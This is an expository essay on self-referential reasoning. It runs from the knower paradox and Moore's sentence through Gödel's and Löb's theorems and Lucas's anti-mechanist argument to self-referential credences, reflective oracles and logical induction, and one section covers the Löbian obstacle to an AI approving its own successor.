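Suppose Anna believes B. By the fourth assumption, she believes that she believes B. By the first and third, she therefore believes the denial of B as well as B, which violates the second assumption. Now suppose she does not believe B. By the fifth assumption, she believes that she does not believe B. By the first and third, she therefore believes B, which contradicts the supposition.

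Without the fifth assumption, Anna can lack an opinion about B as long as she does not notice that she lacks one. Without the fourth, she can believe B while falsely believing that she does not. The fifth is easier to give up for human beings, who have never considered most of the claims they do not believe. But Anna has considered B, and it would be odd if she had to avoid thinking carefully about whether she believes it. The fifth assumption is even harder to give up for a program that could look up any claim in a complete list of its beliefs, because it could check that B was missing.

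Caie keeps a high standard of self-knowledge and changes the logic. The argument above assumes that Anna either believes B or does not. According to Caie, it can be indeterminate whether a rational reasoner believes such a sentence, so neither half of the argument applies. Jerzak adapted part of his theory of knowledge from Caie's work. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for belief than for truth, because whether Anna believes something seems to be a psychological fact about her. If beliefs were entries in a list, it would be hard to see how B's presence on the list could be indeterminate.

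### Moore's sentence and blindspots

The English philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to remarks such as "It is raining but I do not believe it." This sounds absurd when Anna says it, yet it could easily be true, since people often don't believe it is raining when it is. Someone else can say without absurdity that it is raining but Anna does not believe it, and Anna herself can say tomorrow that it was raining today but she did not believe it.

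If Anna believes Moore's sentence, she believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false, so she cannot believe the sentence without error. She cannot believe Buridan's sentence without error either, but she can correctly deny Moore's. If it is raining, she can believe that it is raining, and that belief makes Moore's sentence false. If it is not raining, the sentence is false anyway. In the terms used earlier, "false" is a fixed point for Moore's sentence, whereas Buridan's has none. Moore's sentence is also not about itself, so explaining why it sounds odd requires no theory of self-reference.

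The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a consistent proposition a *blindspot* for a person if that person cannot hold a certain attitude toward it, such as knowledge or belief, at a given time. No one can know that "There is intelligent extra-terrestrial life but no one knows it" is true, but anyone may suspect that it is. Other people can believe "Polar bears have black skin but Anna does not believe it", but Anna cannot. Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence may therefore have to disagree if the proposition is about one of them.

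The argument that the one-day exam announcement is a blindspot for the pupil's knowledge still works if we replace the exam with any other truth and the pupil with any group of people. If there is a truth *p* that nobody knows, then "*p*, and nobody knows *p*" is also true, and nobody can know it. The logician Alonzo Church gave this argument in a referee's report in 1945, and Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. It refutes the view that every truth is knowable, unless every truth is already known to someone. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson regards this as an embarrassment for certain theories rather than a paradox, since it is not part of common sense that we can know everything.

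Blindspots also explain how the pupils can learn something from the announcement about the whole week. The announcement amounts to the claim that the test will be on Monday, Wednesday or Friday and that the pupils will not know the day beforehand. For any single day, the claim that the test will be on that day and the pupils will not know it beforehand is a blindspot for them, but the claim that at least one of several blindspots is true is usually not a blindspot. Anna can reasonably believe that either the number of stars is even and she does not believe it, or the number is odd and she does not believe it.

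On Sunday, the pupils can know that the announcement is true. If there has been no test by Thursday evening, the announcement can be true only if the test is on Friday and the pupils do not know it is. They cannot know both of those things together, so they no longer know that the announcement is true, even though they have forgotten nothing and the teacher has given no sign of being unreliable. Because they no longer know this, she can still surprise them with a test on Friday.

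## What a consistent reasoner cannot prove about itself

Philosophers still disagree about which step of the knower paradox to reject. This disagreement disappears if we replace "know" with "prove". Proof in a formal system has an exact definition, and the sentence "I will never prove this sentence" leads to a limit on what the system can prove, rather than to a contradiction.

### A sentence the reasoner never proves

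A puzzle in Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* illustrates the main idea. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, a native says of a man called Paul, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." Paul has no false beliefs. If he believed that the native was a knight, the remark would be false, so the native would be a knave and Paul's belief would be false. Paul therefore never believes it, which makes the remark true and the native a knight. Paul will never believe that the native is a knave either, because that is false, so he stays forever undecided about something we can work out.

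Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, gives a similar result for any reasoner T that meets three conditions.

- A program can list T's proofs. T has axioms and rules, and the program can check whether a given text follows them.
- T can do basic arithmetic. It can prove the result of any particular calculation with whole numbers.
- T is consistent.

The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Another is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can express most of their subject.

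A proof is a finite text, so it can have a code number, as a formula can. Checking whether one number codes a proof of the sentence with another code number is a mechanical calculation. Arithmetic can therefore express "some number codes a proof in T of sentence number *x*", which we will write as Prov(*x*). Applying the diagonal lemma to "not Prov(*x*)" gives a sentence G for which T proves

G ↔ not Prov(⌜G⌝).

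Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and T can verify this by calculation, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But G implies "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", so T proves that too and is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

The liar argument went one step further, from "L is not true" to "L is true", which seemed to follow because L is the sentence "L is not true". The corresponding step here would go from "T does not prove G" to "T proves G", which does not follow because T need not prove every truth.

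It is harder to show that T doesn't prove the denial of G. The denial states that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, and T can prove this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. If T also proved the denial, it would prove both that such a number exists and, for each particular number, that it isn't the one. Yet no finite set of these theorems need contain a contradiction. Smullyan compares this to a cheque marked "Payable at some bank" in a universe with infinitely many banks. Every bank refuses it, but whoever wrote it can always reply that you haven't tried them all. Gödel excluded such cases by requiring T to be *omega-consistent*, a stronger condition than consistency.

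The American logician J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough if we change the sentence. His version amounts to "If T ever proves this sentence, it will already have proved its denial." Suppose T is consistent and lists its proofs in order. If the thousandth proof proves Rosser's sentence, none of the first thousand proves its denial. T can check this, so it can prove that the sentence was proved before its denial. This contradicts the sentence, so T is inconsistent after all. If the thousandth proof instead proves the denial, none of the first thousand proves the sentence. T can check this too, so it can prove that any proof of the sentence would come after a proof of its denial. That is what the sentence states, so T can prove the sentence as well as its denial and is again inconsistent. A consistent T can therefore prove neither Rosser's sentence nor its denial.

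### "Are you consistent?"

An inconsistent T proves everything, including 0 ≠ 0. T can therefore express its own consistency as "not Prov(⌜0 ≠ 0⌝)".

The proof that a consistent T never proves G uses only elementary steps. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, an online textbook, explains that Peano arithmetic can carry it out. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if it is consistent, it never proves G. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that it never proves G. That statement is equivalent to G, so Peano arithmetic would have proved G, which a consistent system never does. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the general result that no consistent T strong enough to carry out this argument can prove its own consistency.

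If T may state only what it has proved, it cannot answer "yes" to "Are you consistent?" A sound T cannot answer "no" either, because that would be false. Some consistent but unsound systems do answer "no". One example is Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system proves its own inconsistency, but it is consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

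A system's proof of its own consistency would be weak evidence that it is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that one. Smullyan compares trusting such a proof to trusting a man because he says he always tells the truth. He also rejects the popular claim that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stops us from knowing that arithmetic is consistent. We can prove its consistency, but only with a proof that Peano arithmetic cannot reproduce.

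This result mainly damaged a programme of the German mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped to prove that powerful theories are consistent using a much weaker theory that nobody doubted. If ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, no weaker theory can. A stronger theory might, but the proof would hardly reassure anyone who doubted ZFC.

In 2010, Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz published another proof of the second theorem that resembles the pupil's argument about the surprise test. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that for each consistent T there is a length *L* such that T never proves of any particular number that its complexity is greater than *L*. Otherwise a program could search T's proofs for such a number and print the first one it found. For a large enough *L*, this program would be shorter than *L*.

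Only finitely many programs have length *L* or less. Let *N* be one more than the number of these programs, so at least one number from 1 to *N* has complexity greater than *L*. Suppose there is exactly one. We could run all the short programs until they had printed the other *N* − 1 numbers, and so prove that the remaining number is the complex one. Chaitin's theorem says that T cannot prove this, so there must be at least two. If there were exactly two, we could find them in the same way, so there must be at least three. Continuing like this, we conclude that all *N* numbers are complex. This is false, because a very short program can print the number 1.

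The pupil ruled out Friday, then Wednesday, then Monday in much the same way. The mistake here is forgetting that Chaitin's theorem assumes T is consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could carry out the whole argument and would contradict itself about the number 1.

### Reasoners who trust themselves

Smullyan restates these results as facts about imaginary visitors to his island. He defines increasingly self-aware types of reasoner, each also meeting the conditions for the earlier types.

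- **Type 1** believes every truth of propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". If he believes *p* and also believes "if *p*, then *q*", he will come to believe *q*.
- **Type 2** also knows that his beliefs follow this second rule.
- **Type 3** also notices his beliefs. If he believes *p*, he believes that he believes *p*.
- **Type 4** also knows that he always notices them.

Smullyan sees no point in defining a type 5, because a type 4 reasoner already knows that he is of type 4. If we replace "believes" with "proves", Peano arithmetic is of type 4 too.

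Earlier, a native said "You will never believe I'm a knight," and the visitor ended up with a false belief because he thought he was infallible. A type 4 visitor who believes the rules of the island gets into worse trouble by assuming only that he is consistent. He reasons as follows.

1. If I ever believe that this native is a knight, I will believe what he said, namely that I don't believe he is a knight.
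2. I will also notice that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent.
3. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is what he said, so he is a knight.

The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, and notices that he believes it. The native's remark was therefore false, so the visitor also believes that the native is a knave. The visitor has become inconsistent because he believed that he was consistent.

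He could have escaped by doubting the rules of the island, but that option isn't available in Peano arithmetic, because the equivalence between G and "not Prov(⌜G⌝)" is one of its theorems.

Smullyan also describes a visitor who fears that believing in his own consistency would make him inconsistent. Having this fear is enough to make it true, even if no native has said anything to him. If he came to believe that he was consistent, he would notice this belief and infer from his fear that he was inconsistent. He would then believe both that he was consistent and that he was not.

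### Curry's paradox and Löb's theorem

T cannot prove that it never proves a falsehood, since this would imply that it is consistent. The German mathematician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T cannot even prove that it is reliable about one particular claim unless it can already prove that claim.

His proof resembles the paradox of the American logician Haskell Curry, which we met as an objection to Priest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this paradox needs fewer assumptions about logic than the liar paradox. Let C again be a Curry sentence, "If C is true, then F", where F can now be any claim instead of "1 = 0".

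For Löb's theorem, we replace "true" with "provable in T". Suppose T proves "If T proves A, then A" for some claim A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "If T proves S, then A". The table shows Curry's argument beside the corresponding argument in T.

| Step | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose C is true. | Suppose T proves S. |
| 2 | Then what C states holds: if C is true, then F. | Then T proves what S states: if T proves S, then A. |
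| 3 | C is true, by step 1. | T also proves that it proves S, because it can check its own proofs. |
| 4 | So F. | So T proves A, from steps 2 and 3. |
| 5 | | So A, because if T proves A, then A. |
| 6 | Without the supposition, we have shown that if C is true, then F. | Without the supposition, we have shown that if T proves S, then A. |
| 7 | That is what C states, so C is true. | That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S, and can check that it has. |
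| 8 | So F. | So A. |

The main difference is at step 5. Curry's argument lets us infer a sentence from the claim that it is true, and vice versa. But T cannot in general derive A from "T proves A", so it needs the extra assumption about A. Every line in the right-hand column is derived in T, so T proves A. This is Löb's theorem: if T proves "If T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

Smullyan illustrates this with a type 4 reasoner who visits the island for a cure. His doctor has told him that if he believes the cure will work, it will. He trusts the doctor but has no reason to think he will ever believe in the cure. A native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

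The visitor reasons, "Suppose I come to believe he is a knight. Then I'll believe what he said, and I'll notice that I believe he is a knight, so I'll believe that the cure will work. My doctor says that if I believe it will work, it will. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, and he has shown that if he believes this, the cure will work. So he believes that the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it does.

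The second incompleteness theorem follows when A is the claim 0 ≠ 0. Because T proves 0 = 0, it also proves that "If T proves 0 ≠ 0, then 0 ≠ 0" is equivalent to "T never proves 0 ≠ 0", which means that T is consistent. If T could prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it could prove 0 ≠ 0.

The same holds for every claim that T can disprove. A consistent T never proves that 1 + 1 = 3, so the statement "If T proves 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3" is true, but T cannot prove it. T can prove that it is reliable about a claim only if it can prove the claim itself. For example, it can prove "If T proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2" only because it can prove 1 + 1 = 2.

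*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* applies the theorem to a person's mathematical beliefs. Oddly, the theorem implies that I can believe "1 + 1 = 3" does not follow from my mathematical beliefs only if it does follow from them. Most of us do believe that it doesn't follow, and our beliefs still seem consistent. The theorem probably doesn't apply to us, because it requires a reasoner to keep track of all its beliefs and their consequences, as a type 4 reasoner does.

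Löb's theorem also answers a question that the American logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether T can prove a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". It can. T can prove "If I prove H, then H" directly from the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem T proves H, and H is true. H resembles Anna's yes-question, for which either reply was correct, because H would be true if T proved it and false if T did not. Löb's theorem rules out the second possibility, while the truth-teller remains underdetermined.

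### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem is a problem for a program that acts only after proving an action safe. Suppose it can replace itself with a faster program that has the same axioms, T, and follows the same rule. The original cannot predict the successor's specific actions, only that the successor will have proved each one safe in T. Before replacing itself, it must therefore prove that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe.

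*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building agents much like itself, which can then do the same, so the pattern repeats. The original agent relies on T every time it acts, but it cannot justify letting a successor rely on T in the same way. This does not show that the successor is dangerous.

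A program can get round this obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom for each sentence, stating that if T₀ proves the sentence, then the sentence holds. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄, because T₅ can prove that T₄ is reliable.

The drawback is that each generation has weaker axioms than the one before. The program that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor in this way, and starting from T₁₀₀₀ only postpones the problem. A program also can never use this method to approve a successor whose axioms are as strong as its own, which we would want if the successor is supposed to be an improvement.

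The obstacle arises only for programs that demand proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents who maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

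### Lucas and the Whiteley sentence

In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that human minds escape these limits. Suppose someone claims a certain machine reasons just as Lucas does. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. But Lucas can see that the sentence is true, so he is not that machine. He can repeat the argument for any other machine. Lucas concluded that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false", meaning that minds cannot be explained as machines.

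The main weakness of this argument is that G is certain to be true only if the machine is consistent. The machine may be able to prove "If I am consistent, then G", as Peano arithmetic can. Lucas goes further only by adding that the machine is consistent, and it is unclear how he knows this. The German logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms were sound until Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

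It would also not be enough for Lucas to know that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that he would have to know exactly which beliefs they are, so that he could identify them with what the machine proves. He might therefore be a machine without being able to know which one. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a similar objection. In his reply, *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

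Another critic, Hutton, claimed that we are not entitled to assert our own consistency, and gave a statistical argument that any mind might come to accept contradictory claims. Lucas (2003) replied "Maybe not" in *This Gödel is killing me*, but rejected Hutton's reasons. He thought we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if he is right, this doesn't distinguish us from machines, because we could give a machine the same assumption as a new axiom. The enlarged system would then have a new Gödel sentence.

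In a 1951 lecture, Gödel said that nobody can consistently claim both to perceive with certainty that a definite list of axioms is correct and to believe that the list contains all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency does not follow from the axioms. Gödel's claim does not imply that a person can always tell whether a list of axioms is correct.

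Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, did not maintain that Mechanism is true, but he doubted that what looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the question. He is best known for a sentence that turns the trick on Lucas:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

The Whiteley sentence is "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he commits himself to the claim that doing so is inconsistent. Anyone else can assert it without difficulty, and it seems to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses it among the main objections to Lucas.

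By Lucas's reasoning, everyone else would have a kind of mind that he lacks, and so would a machine that only printed the Whiteley sentence. Neither conclusion is plausible. In the earlier example, a bystander could correctly answer the question about Jack's reply, but Jack could not, because the question was about him. The difference between Lucas and the machine may have the same cause.

Lucas could reply that he can see that the sentence is true even if he cannot assert it. But we can change "assert" to "believe", which gives a sentence much like Buridan's. A better reply is that G is a statement of arithmetic with a definite meaning, whereas "consistently assert" is vague and may bring back the problems of the liar paradox. The Whiteley sentence is therefore not an exact copy of G, but it does show that two reasoners need not differ in kind just because one can assert a truth that the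 other cannot.

### Reasoners outside the theorems

The theorems apply only to a reasoner that meets all their conditions. A system that can express addition of whole numbers but not multiplication can be both consistent and complete. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is also consistent and complete, but no program can list them all, so no program could use them as axioms.

People often have inconsistent beliefs, but they don't end up believing everything, because they fail to notice contradictions and don't draw every conclusion that follows. Gödel's theorems place no limit on such reasoners, but this doesn't support Lucas's argument. Making mistakes doesn't enable anyone to see which Gödel sentences are true, and we could also build a machine that makes mistakes.

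The theorems also do not stop anyone from believing things without proof. A mathematician may believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent because its axioms seem true, or because nobody has found a contradiction in it. This belief is safe as long as it is about Peano arithmetic and not about everything she believes. The type 4 visitor also assumed his own consistency without proof. He became inconsistent because his assumption covered all his beliefs, including itself, and because he was certain of it and drew every conclusion that followed. A reasoner who thinks her beliefs are very likely, but not certainly, consistent cannot complete his argument in the same way.

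## Degrees of belief about one's own beliefs

A reasoner who thinks her beliefs are probably consistent has a *credence* in their consistency, which is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Anna could also use credences for liar-like questions, giving "yes" and "no" one half each when neither is a safe answer. But if a sentence is itself about credences, one half may be no safer than any other number.

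### A liar about credence

Let B now be the sentence "Anna's credence in B is below 0.5." Suppose Anna understands B and always knows exactly what her credences are. If her credence in B is 0.3, she knows that B is true and should raise her credence to 1. But 1 is not below 0.5, so B is then false and she should lower her credence to 0, which makes B true again. A credence of exactly 0.5 does not help, because it also makes B false.

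Let *f*(*c*) be the correct credence in B when Anna's credence in B is *c*. If *c* is below 0.5, *f*(*c*) = 1; otherwise, *f*(*c*) = 0. No value of *c* equals *f*(*c*), so *f* has no fixed point. Anna could avoid error about Buridan's sentence by having no opinion about it, but having a credence of 0.5 in B is not the same as having no opinion about B.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives a more ordinary case, adapted from one by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot hide how confident she is, so she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half. If she knows all this and knows her own credence, she is in the same position as Anna.

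*Introspection* is the assumption that Anna knows her own credences, so if her credence in a claim is *x*, she is certain that it is *x*. The laws of probability require her to give the same credence to two claims that she knows to be equivalent. B is equivalent to "My credence in B is below 0.5", and introspection makes her certain that this is true or certain that it is false, so her credence in B must be 1 or 0. But a credence of 1 would make her certain that B is false, and a credence of 0 would make her certain that it is true. Campbell-Moore points out that introspection and the laws of probability therefore contradict each other, though both look harmless.

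Most formal work on credence avoids the problem by using languages that cannot express B. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) instead looks for basic laws of credence that allow such sentences. It treats credence as a predicate so that the diagonal lemma can produce them. If we allow B, Anna has to give up the laws of probability, her exact knowledge of her own mind, or the idea that her credence is a single number.

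### Does accuracy recommend incoherence?

Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, so coherent credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended coherence on grounds of accuracy. He proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be.

Squared error is a common measure of how far credences are from the truth, with lower scores being better. Suppose a man has credence 0.5 that it will rain and credence 1 that it will not. If it stays dry, his first credence is off by 0.5 and his second is right, so he scores 0.5² + 0² = 0.25. If it rains, he scores 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. With the coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75, he would score 0.125 if it stayed dry and 1.125 if it rained, which is better in both cases.

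The truth of B depends on Anna's credence in it, whereas the weather does not depend on what the man believes. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that we should therefore score each set of credences by the facts that would hold if Anna adopted it.

| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | B is then | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |
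| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.2601 + 0.2601 = 0.5202 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = **0.5** |
| 1 | 0 | false | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = **0.25** |

The first five rows are coherent, and 0.5 is the best score that any coherent pair can get. The incoherent pair in the last row scores 0.25, and no pair can do better, because Anna must have either a credence of at least 0.5 in a falsehood or a credence below 0.5 in a truth. Joyce's coherent alternative to the last row is 0.25 and 0.75, as it was for the rain, but if Anna adopted it, B would become true and her score would rise to 1.125. Caie concludes that it can be rational to be incoherent.

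Although the incoherent pair minimises Anna's error, it has a defect that its score does not measure. She is certain that B is false, yet she gives B a credence of 0.5. If she lowered that credence to match her certainty, B would become true, so the pair is not a fixed point.

Joyce's own reply, as Carr reports in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, is to judge the act of adopting credences separately from the resulting state of mind. He compares adopting them to taking a pill that would make someone choose badly in a later problem but leave him richer. Taking the pill may be sensible even though the later choice is irrational. Similarly, we might advise Anna to adopt the incoherent pair while regarding the resulting state as defective.

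Carr thinks that this reply works at best for self-defeating cases like Anna's, and offers a self-fulfilling one. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. If you are certain of success, you will succeed, and if you are certain of failure, you will fail, so your error is 0 either way. Any credence in between leaves you with some error. Caie's way of scoring accuracy therefore requires you to be certain one way or the other. But the teacher has given you no more reason to expect success than failure. It would be odd if the evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but did not permit being unsure. Joyce's distinction does not help here, because there is nothing wrong with certainty of success as a state of mind, and the fault would have to lie in how you arrived at it.

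Carr's example is the best reason to think that a credence should not count as better because it changes the facts. If you become certain of success only because certainty would make you succeed, you are arranging to be right rather than responding to evidence. Campbell-Moore adds that Caie's rule has worse consequences than incoherence. In other self-referential cases it requires negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and its verdicts depend on how we measure error. She suggests that Anna should instead use her current credences to judge alternatives, without supposing that adopting one would change what is true. By this method, if Anna gives B and not-B 0.5 each, she expects an error of 0.5 from those credences and 0.75 from the incoherent pair.

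These replies weaken the appeal of Joyce's argument, which seemed to explain coherence by the aim of being right. Carr accepts that this explanation no longer works if we ignore a belief's effects on its own truth. The credences 0.25 and 0.75 would be closer to the truth than Anna's incoherent pair only if she did not adopt them, and it is hard to see why someone who wants to be right should care about that. The replies also do not give Anna a stable credence, because if she knows that her credence in B is exactly 0.5, she still knows that B is false.

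Betting does not settle the matter either. Suppose Anna will buy or sell, at a price equal to her credence, a ticket that pays $1 if B is true. If her credence is 0.5, she will buy the ticket for 50 cents and get nothing back, because B is false. If her credence is 0.4, she will sell it for 40 cents and have to pay out $1, because B is true. Anyone who knows Anna's credence can take money from her, whatever that credence is, even if she is incoherent. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases Anna should not bet according to her credences.

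Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgment about sentences like B. This resembles staying silent in answer to the no-question and has the same weakness. We can change the sentence to "Anna's credence in this sentence is below 0.5, or she has suspended judgment about it." If Anna suspends judgment, the sentence is true, and she can work out that it is.

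### How a jump destroys a fixed point

Suppose we draw *f* on a square, with Anna's credence along the bottom and the correct credence up the side. Fixed points lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two are equal. The graph of *f* starts at the top left, above the diagonal, and ends at the bottom right, below it. If we could draw it without lifting the pencil, it would cross the diagonal. It misses the diagonal only because it jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5.

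This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous function maps every point of a line segment, a solid square or a solid cube to a point in that same shape, then it maps at least one point to itself. A function is *continuous* if a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. The theorem also holds in higher dimensions, so it covers a reasoner with credences in many sentences that refer to one another.

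One way to remove the jump is to change the example so that Alice's boss uses a threshold of 0.8 but can't read her confidence perfectly. She is sure of promotion if her credence is 0.79 or less and sure to miss it if her credence is 0.81 or more. In between, her chance falls steadily from 1 to 0, so at a credence *c* it is (0.81 − *c*)/0.02. This equals *c* when *c* = 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794, so she can know exactly that she has this credence and still keep it. The better the boss reads her confidence, the closer this stable credence gets to 0.8.

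Anna can't rely on continuity, because the wording of B sets a sharp threshold at 0.5. But in 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a version of Brouwer's theorem for functions that allow more than one value at a point. If the permitted values at each point have no gaps between them, and the graph includes its own edges, then some point is among its own permitted values. If we fill in the jump at 0.5 with a vertical line from 0 to 1, the graph meets these conditions and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. To use this solution, we have to explain how any value from 0 to 1 could be correct when Anna's credence is exactly 0.5.

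We can also give up the idea that a credence is a single number. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability. A Kripkean Proposal* (Campbell-Moore 2015) extends Kripke's fixed-point construction to probability, so that some sentences get only a range of values. Suppose all we can say about Anna's credence in B is that it lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't settle whether it is below 0.5, so it doesn't settle whether B is true, and the range stays the same. The drawback is much the same as for Kripke's gaps. Campbell-Moore explains in her thesis that the construction does not give probability 1 to "Either the liar sentence is true or it is not", although the usual laws of probability require it.

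### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues kept the laws of probability and weakened introspection. They started from Tarski's theorem, which shows that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why they replaced truth values with probabilities instead of adding a third value, "undefined". A third value makes many interesting sentences undefined, not only the paradoxes, and a probability preserves much more information about them.

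They add a symbol P for the probability of a sentence to the language itself. The reasoner's credences must satisfy the following principle for every sentence S and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(S) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(⌜S⌝) < *b*) = 1.

If Anna's credence lies strictly between two fractions, she is certain that it does. She can choose the fractions as close together as she likes, but she never knows the exact value.

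This is enough to give her a stable credence in B. If her credence were 0.3, it would lie between 0.2 and 0.4. She would be certain of this, and therefore certain that B was true, which contradicts a credence of 0.3. The same argument rules out every number except 0.5. If her credence is 0.5, the principle makes her certain that it lies within any interval around 0.5, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501. But the principle never makes her certain that her credence is below 0.5, or certain that it is not. She can give each possibility a credence of 0.5, which is also her credence in B.

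Anna's function had a jump at 0.5 when her introspection was exact. With limited precision, the principle fills the jump by permitting any credence in "My credence in B is below 0.5" at that point, as Kakutani's theorem requires. Christiano and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to prove that some credences satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, but their proof doesn't provide a practical way to calculate them.

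The reasoner can still be wrong about itself. Let E be the sentence "Anna's credence in E is below 1." If her credence in E were 0.9, she would be certain that it was between 0.8 and 0.95, so she would be certain of E, and her credence would be 1. Every other credence below 1 is ruled out in the same way. Her credence in E must therefore be 1, which means she is certain of E even though it is false. She is also certain that her credence in E is above 0.999, and above every other fraction less than 1, so her error about it is smaller than any positive fraction. The error hardly matters in practice, but it means that Anna is not a sound reasoner.

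### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used randomness to fill in the jump in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of a fixed kind. Theirs answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program prints 1 greater than *p*?" The program may toss coins and consult the oracle. For programs that always print 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is greater than *p* and "no" when it is less. When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

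A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 is greater than 0.8 and then do the opposite, printing 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if it answers "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes", because the program would never print 1, and also if it always answered "no", because the program would always print 1. But the oracle can answer "no" with probability 0.8 and "yes" with probability 0.2. The program then prints 1 with a probability of exactly 0.8, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

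Fallenstein and colleagues prove, again by a theorem like Kakutani's, that some oracle follows these rules for every program at once. They use it to describe players who must each predict the others, which would otherwise lead to an endless regress. With a reflective oracle, such players can reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. However, no ordinary computer program can replace the oracle in every case. The oracle's reply to the contrary program, like a "no" from a god who tosses a coin, also carries no information about what that program will print this time.

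### Prices that nobody can exploit

Even without self-reference, the laws of probability require too much of a real reasoner. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a theorem of mathematics, so a coherent reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain about the digit, even if she hasn't calculated it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a standard that a program can meet while it is still working out such facts.

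The program's credences serve as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.6 corresponds to a price of 60 cents. Every day, the program sets new prices, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell at these prices. Each trader must work out its orders in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time it takes on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A *logical inductor* is a program whose prices no such trader can exploit.

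This condition has many consequences. Suppose a simple procedure produces an endless list of theorems with very long proofs. If their prices stayed low, a trader could buy each one, wait for the proof and make unlimited money. A logical inductor must therefore give high prices to the later theorems on the list long before anyone proves them. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor's credence that any one of them is a 7 must approach 10%.

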